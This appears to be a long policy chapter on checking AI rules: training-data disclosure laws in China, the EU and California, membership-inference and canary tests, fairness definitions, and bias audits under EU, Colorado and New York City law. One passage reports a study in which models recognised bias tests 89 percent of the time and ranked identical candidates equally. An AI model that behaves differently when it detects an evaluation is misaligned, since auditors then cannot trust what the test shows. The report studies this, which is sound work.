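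A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers only training data. In November 2025, seven months after China issued it, translators at Georgetown University had not found a public copy of the final text. The draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would require a record of origin for every item. For a web page, the record is its address; for a purchased dataset, it includes the names of the dataset and the supplier; and for a user's input, it includes the user's identification number. Reviewers would then compare a sample of web data with the recorded addresses.

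This check is stronger than reading a policy because a second reviewer with the same access could repeat it. But it shows only where the provider found a copy, not whether the website had the right to post it. Neither text requires the provider to publish these records, so outsiders have little evidence for judging compliance.

### Europe: a copyright policy and a public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act sets a process rule and a disclosure rule for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* explains that industry asked for more time, but EU legislators kept the enforcement date of August 2, 2026 when they agreed on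 a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus.

Providers fill in a six-page template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". They describe the model, the sources of its data and how they handled opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data generated by other models.

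According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people enforce their rights, but it should also be comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed. These aims conflict because a photographer who wants to enforce a copyright needs to know whether the developer used a particular picture, or at least a particular website.

The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries up to January 12, 2026 and found five. Many major providers had released updated models by then, but none had published a summary. The researchers' tracker counted 39 summaries on August 7, five days after enforcement began. By early December the count was 80, with 46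 models still lacking a summary they appeared to need, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Most providers seem to have waited until they risked fines.

The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary for transparency and usefulness using 242 measures. The best grades went to small or public projects that favour open data. Pleias, a French company, got an A+ for both on one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness for its first Apertus model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

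These grades apply only to the documents. Outsiders cannot see most providers' training data, so a summary that is clear and looks complete could score well even if it left out a pirated library.

Many summaries also lacked information that would have let outsiders begin checking them. The AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they had used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. An author who knew the version could look up whether it included a particular page. Other answers were too vague to be wrong, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

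The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker cites a press report that the Office is also investigating the summaries. Requests for information could reveal more than the template does, because the Office can ask a provider to explain a gap.

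### California: AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems open to Californians, including free ones, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems released since January 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether the data contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers need not list individual works or show that they used them lawfully.

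OpenAI's disclosure groups the training data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The disclosure from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also uses broad categories. An illustrator can learn from either disclosure that the company trained on public material, but not whether that material included any of their drawings.

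The law has no penalty of its own. A California State Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, and the state's justice department has requested money to do so.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. It also argued that the law is too vague and compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued. The judge complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

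xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force in the meantime. Some legal experts fear that a broad ruling for the company could undo other AI transparency laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July.

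California's lawyers defend the law partly on the grounds that it requires only high-level descriptions, and they say xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. A law that required a searchable list of sources would be much more useful to copyright owners, but easier to attack as a forced disclosure of trade secrets.

Copyright lawsuits can produce more detail, because a court can order a company to answer specific questions, but the answers may still be incomplete. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, over a span of 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could doubt the list because it was implausibly short, but a list that left out one title in a hundred would have looked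 normal.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

If the records are incomplete or secret, the other option is to test the model. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy threat in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, because just appearing in a hospital's dataset can reveal something about a patient.

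A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. These probabilities tend to be slightly higher for text the model was trained on. The tester combines them into a score and flags the text as training data if the score is above a threshold. But predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, also scores high. Better tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the text.

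*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this can work under unusually good conditions. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the model's training data and the order in which they were used. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with the chosen documents inserted. They used the institute's original model as the reference, since its training data were identical except for the insertions.

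Inserting a new document into the training data once made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable on average. The test scored a document the model had trained on higher than one it had not 77 percent of the time. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the documents not used in training, the test identified only 3.8 percent of those that were. The best refinement, which set a separate threshold for each type of source, raised this to 31.4 percent.

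The basic test would be poor evidence in court. If a developer had used 1,000 of 10,000 suspected documents, the test would correctly flag 38 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so about 70 percent of its flags would be wrong.

Few outsiders would do even that well, because nobody can obtain an otherwise identical version of a commercial model trained without the document in question. Without any reference model, the tests did little better than chance. Repetition made detection much easier, and the test caught most papers that the researchers had inserted four to eight times, at the same 1 percent false positive rate.

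### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

Banaei and colleagues could count false accusations because they knew which documents they had left out of the training data. In a dispute with a commercial developer, the question at issue is whether a document was left out.

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) that no improvement in membership inference tests will make it possible to prove that a model was trained on a given text. To measure a test's false positive rate, a tester must know how the model would have treated the text if the developer had left it out of the training data. That would mean retraining the model many times on data that only the developer has.

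Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model cannot have seen. But newer articles mention newer events, so a test may detect an article's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. Banaei and colleagues cite work showing that programs with no access to the model could beat the best reported tests on several such collections. Using articles from just before and just after the cut-off reduces the difference in age. It also restricts the test to articles from those few weeks, and the developer may have last visited the website hosting them a year earlier, so even the older ones may not be in the training data.

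Text that exists in several versions, such as a news agency story that many papers print with small changes, can also cause false accusations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained a model on some versions of news articles and then tested whether versions they had left out would be identified as training data. They had set the test to a false positive rate of 1 percent, but it flagged 99.7 percent of the absent versions. Removing close copies before training did not solve the problem, because looser copies remained. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that a defendant could use such errors to discredit an auditor in court.

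This is a serious problem for lawful provenance. If a developer licensed a story from one newspaper, the test would suggest that it had also taken the version on a rival's website. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report only that the model was trained on some version of the text, which their test detected reliably.

A developer can make copying harder to detect by paraphrasing texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues used other models to paraphrase the training texts, then trained on the paraphrases. Nine published tests for whether a model was trained on a given text became much less accurate, although some signal remained in certain set-ups. A paraphrase may still infringe copyright, so a negative test result would not show that the developer acted lawfully.

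### Whole collections

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals to test whether a developer used the collection as a whole, a method called dataset inference. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the researchers had trained on the collection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public version of the model from before the final stage of training.

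These are small numbers for a newspaper, but it would need to match each published article with a similar one it had never published. One proposal is to use unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that drafts differ in quality from finished articles, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne, a model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data included reviews and fan pages. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

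### Canaries and extraction

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof, including the canary, a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. A newspaper could put a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page. The newspaper could later test a model by comparing the probability the model gives to the real number with the probabilities it gives to all the other possible numbers.

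If the model was not trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, because the newspaper drew it at random. The chance that it ranks in the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k*/*N*. With a billion possible numbers, if the newspaper accuses the developer only when the real one ranks in the top ten million, the false positive rate is at most 1 percent. The newspaper can calculate this limit without seeing the training data or retraining a model.

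A canary also gives more evidence of the source than other tests do, since it marks one publisher's copy of a text. But the developer could still have got it from another website that copied the page along with the canary. Developers may also remove canaries when they clean their data, and canaries don't help with anything already online. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that are harder to notice and reports good detection even after paraphrasing, but its evidence comes from simulations.

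Extraction is the most intuitive proof that a model was trained on a text. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce several sentences of an unusual text word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. Plaintiffs in several copyright suits have relied on such output. Researchers usually look for a match of about 50 tokens or more and make sure that the prompt does not contain the answer. But the model may have learned even a long passage from a quotation on someone else's website, and the output does not show whether the developer had a licence. A failure to extract a text proves very little, because models cannot reproduce most of what they were trained on.

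All these methods are therefore better suited to accusers than to regulators. A copyright owner needs to show that a developer used certain works, while a regulator confirming lawful provenance has to know that nothing in the whole corpus is unlawful. Research on showing that even a single dataset is absent is at an early stage. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) is one recent attempt.

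### Proof with the developer's help

The most direct way to check a whole corpus needs the developer's cooperation. In the scheme proposed by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the developer gives a verifier a training transcript containing the data, the code and a series of saved copies of the model. The verifier can repeat the training from one saved copy and see whether the result matches the next. Because models briefly do better on data they have just seen, the verifier can also test the saved copies on the data in the transcript. If the developer swapped the real data for a harmless substitute, the copies should not show that improvement.

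Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier has to check samples and may miss small omissions. The verifier also needs access to data that developers treat as secret. Even a perfect transcript shows only what the developer trained on, so someone would still have to check the licences.

The OLMo experiment shows that outsiders can repeat a real stage of training when a developer publishes enough. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order of more than 12 million blocks of text and reran the stage with the official settings. But that stage covered only 50 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in an earlier stage, and the model is tiny by commercial standards. None of the three rules requires a training transcript, although the item-by-item records in the Chinese draft would provide part of one.

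### What prompted the research

Membership inference began as privacy research, years before any of these laws. Copyright lawsuits have since given it a new purpose. Zhang and colleagues cite the cases against Stability AI, GitHub and OpenAI as a reason to study what would count as proof, and Ertan and colleagues built their experiment around an imaginary trial. The lawsuits probably did more to expose the weaknesses of existing tests than to produce a reliable one. Courts can also decide cases without such tests. Ertan and colleagues note that in 2025 a US federal court decided a major case about training on books entirely from documents and the company's admissions.

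There is less sign that the disclosure laws have led to better tests of models. Article 53 did lead directly to Blankvoort and colleagues' grading method, which outsiders can repeat and nobody would have needed without the law. But the method tests only the summaries, so a developer can improve its grade without changing how it obtains its data.

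## Absence of bias: conflicting definitions and Europe's data rules

Whether a system is free from bias is harder to determine than whether a developer has a licence for a text, because "unbiased" has several exact meanings. A system that is unbiased in one sense is usually biased in another.

### Three meanings of fairness

Take software that reads job applications, predicts who would do the job well and recommends those people to the employer. A tester who wants to know whether it treats two groups fairly could check for any of these:

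- Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity: the software recommends the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: among applicants who would do the job badly, the software wrongly recommends the same share of each group, and among those who would do it well, it wrongly rejects the same share of each group.
- Equal predictive value: a recommendation turns out to be right equally often in each group.

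A good applicant whom the software rejects will care most about error rates, while an employer deciding how far to trust a recommendation will care more about predictive value.

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Supporters of the tool replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

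Both sides were right about the numbers, because COMPAS had nearly equal predictive value for Black and White defendants but very different error rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) reanalysed ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida. The false positive rate was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for White defendants. But 51 percent of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the White defendants. Together, these figures imply that a high-risk label was right about 62 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59 percent for White defendants.

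### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova showed that this was not a peculiarity of COMPAS. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted property, such as being able to do the job well. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the property whom the software recommends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom it recommends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommendations that are right.

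The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the software makes *N* × *p* × TPR correct recommendations and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR wrong ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of wrong to correct recommendations, which equals (1 − PPV) / PPV by the definition of PPV. Solving this equation for FPR gives the formula.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and TPR is 0.6 in both groups, and the base rates are 50 and 20 percent. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

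| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended, and would do it well | 300 | 120 |
| Recommended, but would do it badly | 75 | 30 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 75 of 500, or 15% | 30 of 800, or 3.75% |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 15% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as an unsuitable applicant from group B. The vendor could remove that difference by recommending 120 unsuitable applicants from group B instead of 30, but then only half of the recommendations from group B would be right. Equal selection rates would produce even more wrong recommendations. If the software recommended 375 people from group B, where only 200 would do the job well, at least 175 of those recommendations would be wrong.

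Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They started from three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 70 percent of the people in each group who get a score of 70 percent should have the property. The second is that people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups. The third is the same requirement for people who lack the property.

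The conflict takes only a few lines of algebra. Call the average score of people who have the property *y* and the average score of those who lack it *x*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*

which rearranges to *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. That is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or the score is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a score that nearly meets all three must be close to one of those two cases.

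More accurate software narrows the gap in error rates. With a PPV of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.9, the false positive rates in the example would be about 4.7 percent for group A and 1.2 percent for group B. Greater accuracy does not narrow the gap in selection rates, since even a perfect predictor would recommend 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

The base rates may themselves be biased. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate is too high. A hiring tool that learns from managers' ratings has the same weakness. Equal predictive value then means only that the tool predicts a biased measure equally well for each group.

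### Can the law leave the choice open?

Compliance with a rule that demands "no bias" cannot be verified unless the rule says which kind of bias it means. Two competent testers could agree on every measurement of the same software and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is biased. Kleinberg and colleagues write that almost any set of risk scores is open to natural criticism on the grounds of bias, whether a machine or a person produced it.

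One reply is that the law should not choose a single definition, because the right one depends on what the prediction is for. Chouldechova, who calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, notes that a high risk score in sentencing can mean a harsher penalty, so a false positive harms the defendant. But US federal courts also use a risk score to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and there a false positive may benefit the person. A statute that fixed one error rate for both uses would therefore be wrong for one of them.

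Courts already make such choices. Under EU law on indirect discrimination, they decide whether an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the practice is a justified means to a legitimate aim. A judge can apply that test to a hiring tool without a general theory of fairness.

That is a good argument against a universal definition, but each case still needs a definition. A court decides after someone has been harmed, on the facts of one dispute. A vendor that has to show compliance before selling needs to know which rate to measure, and so does whoever checks the vendor's work. A regulator could choose a rate for each use, as New York City did when it based its audits of hiring tools on selection rates. It would also have to decide how finely to divide people into groups, since Chouldechova found that false positive rates still differed between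 Black and White defendants with similar criminal records.

### Why language models are harder to test

All of these formulas compare a prediction with a fact. A hiring score is a prediction, and the employee's later performance may be the fact to compare it with. A bedtime story written by a language model offers no prediction or fact to compare, but a model that always makes the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man is biased in an ordinary sense of the word.

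*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that general-purpose models cannot meet the fairness frameworks built for narrow uses. The same model drafts emails, ranks applicants and answers medical questions for many different populations, and each combination of task and population calls for its own standard. A developer also cannot simply withhold a sensitive attribute such as gender, because signs of it appear throughout ordinary text, whereas a table of applicants has a gender column that is easy to delete. The argument is strongest against certifying the model as a whole. It leaves open whether someone could test one use of the model, such as screening applications for a particular job.

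Developers usually report bias benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of questions designed to bring out stereotypes. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests predict behaviour in more realistic tasks. They gave seven models three short tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation. One test measured whether the next word after "accountant is" was more likely to be male or female. The models then wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. Using the short tests to pick the least biased model worked no better than picking at random. Results from the three writing tasks didn't match one another either, so replacing the benchmark with one realistic task would not have solved the problem.

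*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that measured bias varied with the task. Models that handle both images and text had average bias scores of 1.48 on exam-style questions, 4.67 when they explained terms and 27.23 when they wrote stories. A regulator who relied on the exam results alone would have missed the higher scores on the other two tasks. According to *HALF* (2025), most bias benchmarks are not based on real deployments. It proposes grouping tests by field of use and weighting the results by the harm at stake. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of test sets, found that many widely used ones are unrepresentative or otherwise skewed.

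Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the upper class. The models first guessed people's social status from their surnames alone. They then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same file appearing under different surnames. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash made the strongest association, scoring elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for high status on a 100-point scale, yet the surname made practically no difference to its decisions. Only Llama 4 Maverick detectably favoured elite names in its decisions, and only slightly, though its association was among the weakest. Eight models are too few to rule out a link between association and decisions, but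 the results show that measuring a model's associations can't replace testing its decisions.

### Swapping the names

Labour economists have long tested decisions the way Abdullah X did. They send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and count the replies. The method avoids the conflict between definitions because the two applicants have the same qualifications, whatever the base rates of their groups.

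*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment on large American employers. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. The pattern for men and women was similar. Gao and colleagues think developers overcorrected for the original bias, though they did not test this directly.

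Finding gaps of this size takes a lot of data. GPT-3.5-turbo treated both applicants alike in more than 22,600 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. At these rates, an auditor who tested 240 pairs would expect the model to choose only one applicant in about 14 of them, and to choose the White applicant in nine or ten of those. An unbiased model could easily produce that result by chance.

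The design of a test can also affect its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as names helped or hurt any group, and possibly more.

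When the four applications were identical apart from names that signalled race, the models ranked them all equal every time. When asked what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The same happened when the applications differed only in a hobby. Such an obvious test therefore does not show how a model ranks real candidates, who are never identical. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models identified it as a fairness test without prompting only 2 percent of the time.

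To test what their method could miss, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings. The method reliably recovered the large disparities but not ones as small as the disputed effects. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as an earlier study had reported, but they could not do so for lending or triage. They warn against treating their result as proof of fairness. It also does not contradict the result of Gao and colleagues, who used other prompts and mostly other models.

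Testers outside the United States would need different names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes that fairness categories from Western countries transfer poorly to India, where some studies have found that models shortlist applicants with dominant-caste names more often. A European tester might want to check for bias against Roma or Turkish applicants, which a list of distinctively Black American names would do little to reveal.

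A name-swapping test also misses any bias that comes from the rest of the application. Suppose a model marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women. It could give the same score to applications that differ only in name and still reject a far larger share of women than men. Detecting this requires data on real applicants, including each person's group, and Europe's AI rules conflict with its privacy rules over the use of that data.

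### Article 10: from "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The EU's AI Act addresses bias mainly through rules on the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal would have required these data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Under a literal reading, a dataset of a million records with one wrong date of birth would have violated this requirement.

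The first compromise text from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), left out Articles 8 to 22 for lack of time, so the member states did not reach the clause until later. The two later positions softened the demand in different ways.

| Text | Errors | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "free of errors" | "representative" |
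| Council, December 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | "representative" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" | "sufficiently representative" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | "sufficiently representative" |

Parliament's wording would have made this a process rule. A reviewer could have checked from the records whether the provider had vetted its data, although the law firm Baker Botts thought even this version might be technically demanding. The Council kept the outcome rule and added a feasibility qualifier, and the final text uses the Council's wording on errors. It also measures completeness against the system's intended purpose, so a tool for hiring nurses in Portugal does not need data on welders in Finland.

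In 2024 Marino still listed the removal of errors among the Act's "arguably-unattainable" requirements, but the criticism he cited dates from 2021 and 2022 and fits the original proposal better. A provider can remove errors "to the best extent possible", as the Act requires, even if it cannot remove them all. That wording is still stricter than "reasonably free from errors", Marino and Lane's later paraphrase. A reasonable provider may stop cleaning its data when the cost outweighs the benefit, while "the best extent possible" has no obvious stopping point.

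This makes the duty hard to check. A reviewer can estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of records with their sources, but the Act sets no maximum. To prove a breach, the reviewer would have to show that the provider could have done better. Some errors also have no source to check against. If a recruiter marked an applicant "unsuitable" in 2015, the record may accurately copy a prejudiced judgement. The data would then contain no clerical errors but would still train a model to discriminate.

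### The duty to look for bias

According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate any they find. Both rules govern the provider's process. The article does not require the finished system to be free of bias or specify how to measure bias.

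China's standard avoids choosing a measure of bias in another way, by listing kinds of discriminatory content for reviewers to look for in a model's answers. Reviewers can find insults this way, but they can't tell whether the model rejects people from one group more often than people from another.

A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was given the job of making the European duty concrete. James Davenport, who led its working group on data and bias, presented the state of the drafts in June 2025, almost a year after the Act came into force. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) gives an outline of the bias standard, with sections on examples of bias, on assessing it and on reducing it. The entry for how to measure bias reads "Measures of bias (help welcomed)".

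Searching the training data for bias can also miss bias that enters later. If Gao and colleagues are right about why newer models favour Black and female applicants, the cause is how developers adjusted the models after the main training on large amounts of text, so counting the groups in that text would not reveal it. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model may be unable to do this count at all, because the supplier keeps the training data private.

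### Measuring bias without knowing who is who

To compare how a system treats ethnic groups, a tester has to know who belongs to each. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so checks for bias against women or older people face fewer obstacles. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between anti-discrimination law and data protection law. A provider that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but can't tell whether it discriminates against them on that basis.

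Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made a narrow exception, letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, subject to six conditions. One was that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Davenport's group did not try to turn Article 10(5) into a standard because it was a permission rather than a requirement and the committee lacked the expertise. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

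Under the condition on synthetic data, a provider that only wants to test by swapping names has little justification for using data on real people's ethnicity, because invented applicants are enough for that test. Measuring error rates or predictive value requires real people with known outcomes, because invented applicants never start work and nobody can know whether rejecting them was a mistake. Whether a provider may use sensitive data could therefore depend on which definition of fairness it adopts, and the Act leaves that choice open.

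In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting many more organisations use sensitive data for this purpose, and on easier terms. The EU's data protection authorities said in January 2026 that such processing should remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Parliament and the Council agreed and restored the strict necessity test, the law firm Cooley reports, but they still let the wider group of organisations use the data.

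The result is Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act in place of Article 10(5). It has applied since July 27, 2026, so that providers can begin looking for bias well before the duties on high-risk systems apply. The same regulation postponed those duties.

| | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Allowed | Allowed |
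| Organisations that use high-risk systems | Not covered | Allowed |
| Providers and users of other AI systems and models | Not covered | Allowed |
| Test | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |

The change matters because bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system as well as from how the provider built it. An employer can now check whether a recruitment tool that looked fair in the vendor's tests rejects too many of the employer's own applicants from one ethnic group. The regulation's preamble gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of services. Developers of general-purpose language models also gain a legal basis they lacked under Article 10(5).

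For the newly covered organisations this is only a permission, since Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. An employer that suspects its software of discriminating may prefer not to find out, because a record of the disparity could help a rejected applicant in court. Many organisations also have no data on ethnicity, and Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone to supply it.

The safeguards make independent checking harder. Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These are sensible protections for people whose religion or health is recorded, but they prevent an outside auditor from repeating the provider's calculation on the same data. Article 74 of the Act gives regulators access to training data, but they can inspect only what the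 provider still has. After the deletion, the main evidence that the system treats ethnic groups equally may be the provider's own account.

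## Bias duties in Colorado and New York City

The EU regulates a provider's data, while Colorado and New York City wrote laws about the decisions that software helps make about people. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, and let them decide how to measure it, but the legislature repealed that duty before it took effect. New York City's law prescribes a calculation for hiring software and requires employers to publish the result. The city has enforced this requirement since July 2023, though not very actively.

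### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of AI and disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

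Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) had to take "reasonable care" to protect Coloradans from any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of such discrimination. A lender that took reasonable care would not have breached this duty, even if its software turned down too many Black applicants. Taking no care could have been a breach even if the software treated everyone alike.

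The bill also listed specific steps. Deployers had to:

- run a programme for managing the risk of algorithmic discrimination;
- complete an impact assessment of each system every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- review each system every year to make sure it was not causing algorithmic discrimination;
- tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that it had.

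Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the first three.

In the impact assessment, the deployer had to analyse the risk of discrimination, describe what it had done about that risk, and list "any metrics" it used to evaluate the system. The bill named no metric, so each deployer could choose its own definition of fairness. The deployer only had to include what it reasonably knew or could obtain. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race except for home loans, so many lenders would have had little data for comparing outcomes by race.

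If the attorney general sued a company that had followed the steps, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

Following a recognised risk framework helped companies in two ways. First, a deployer's risk programme was judged under the act against frameworks such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Second, a company that broke the act had a defence if it could prove that it had found and corrected the violation itself, for example through adversarial testing, and had otherwise complied with such a framework.

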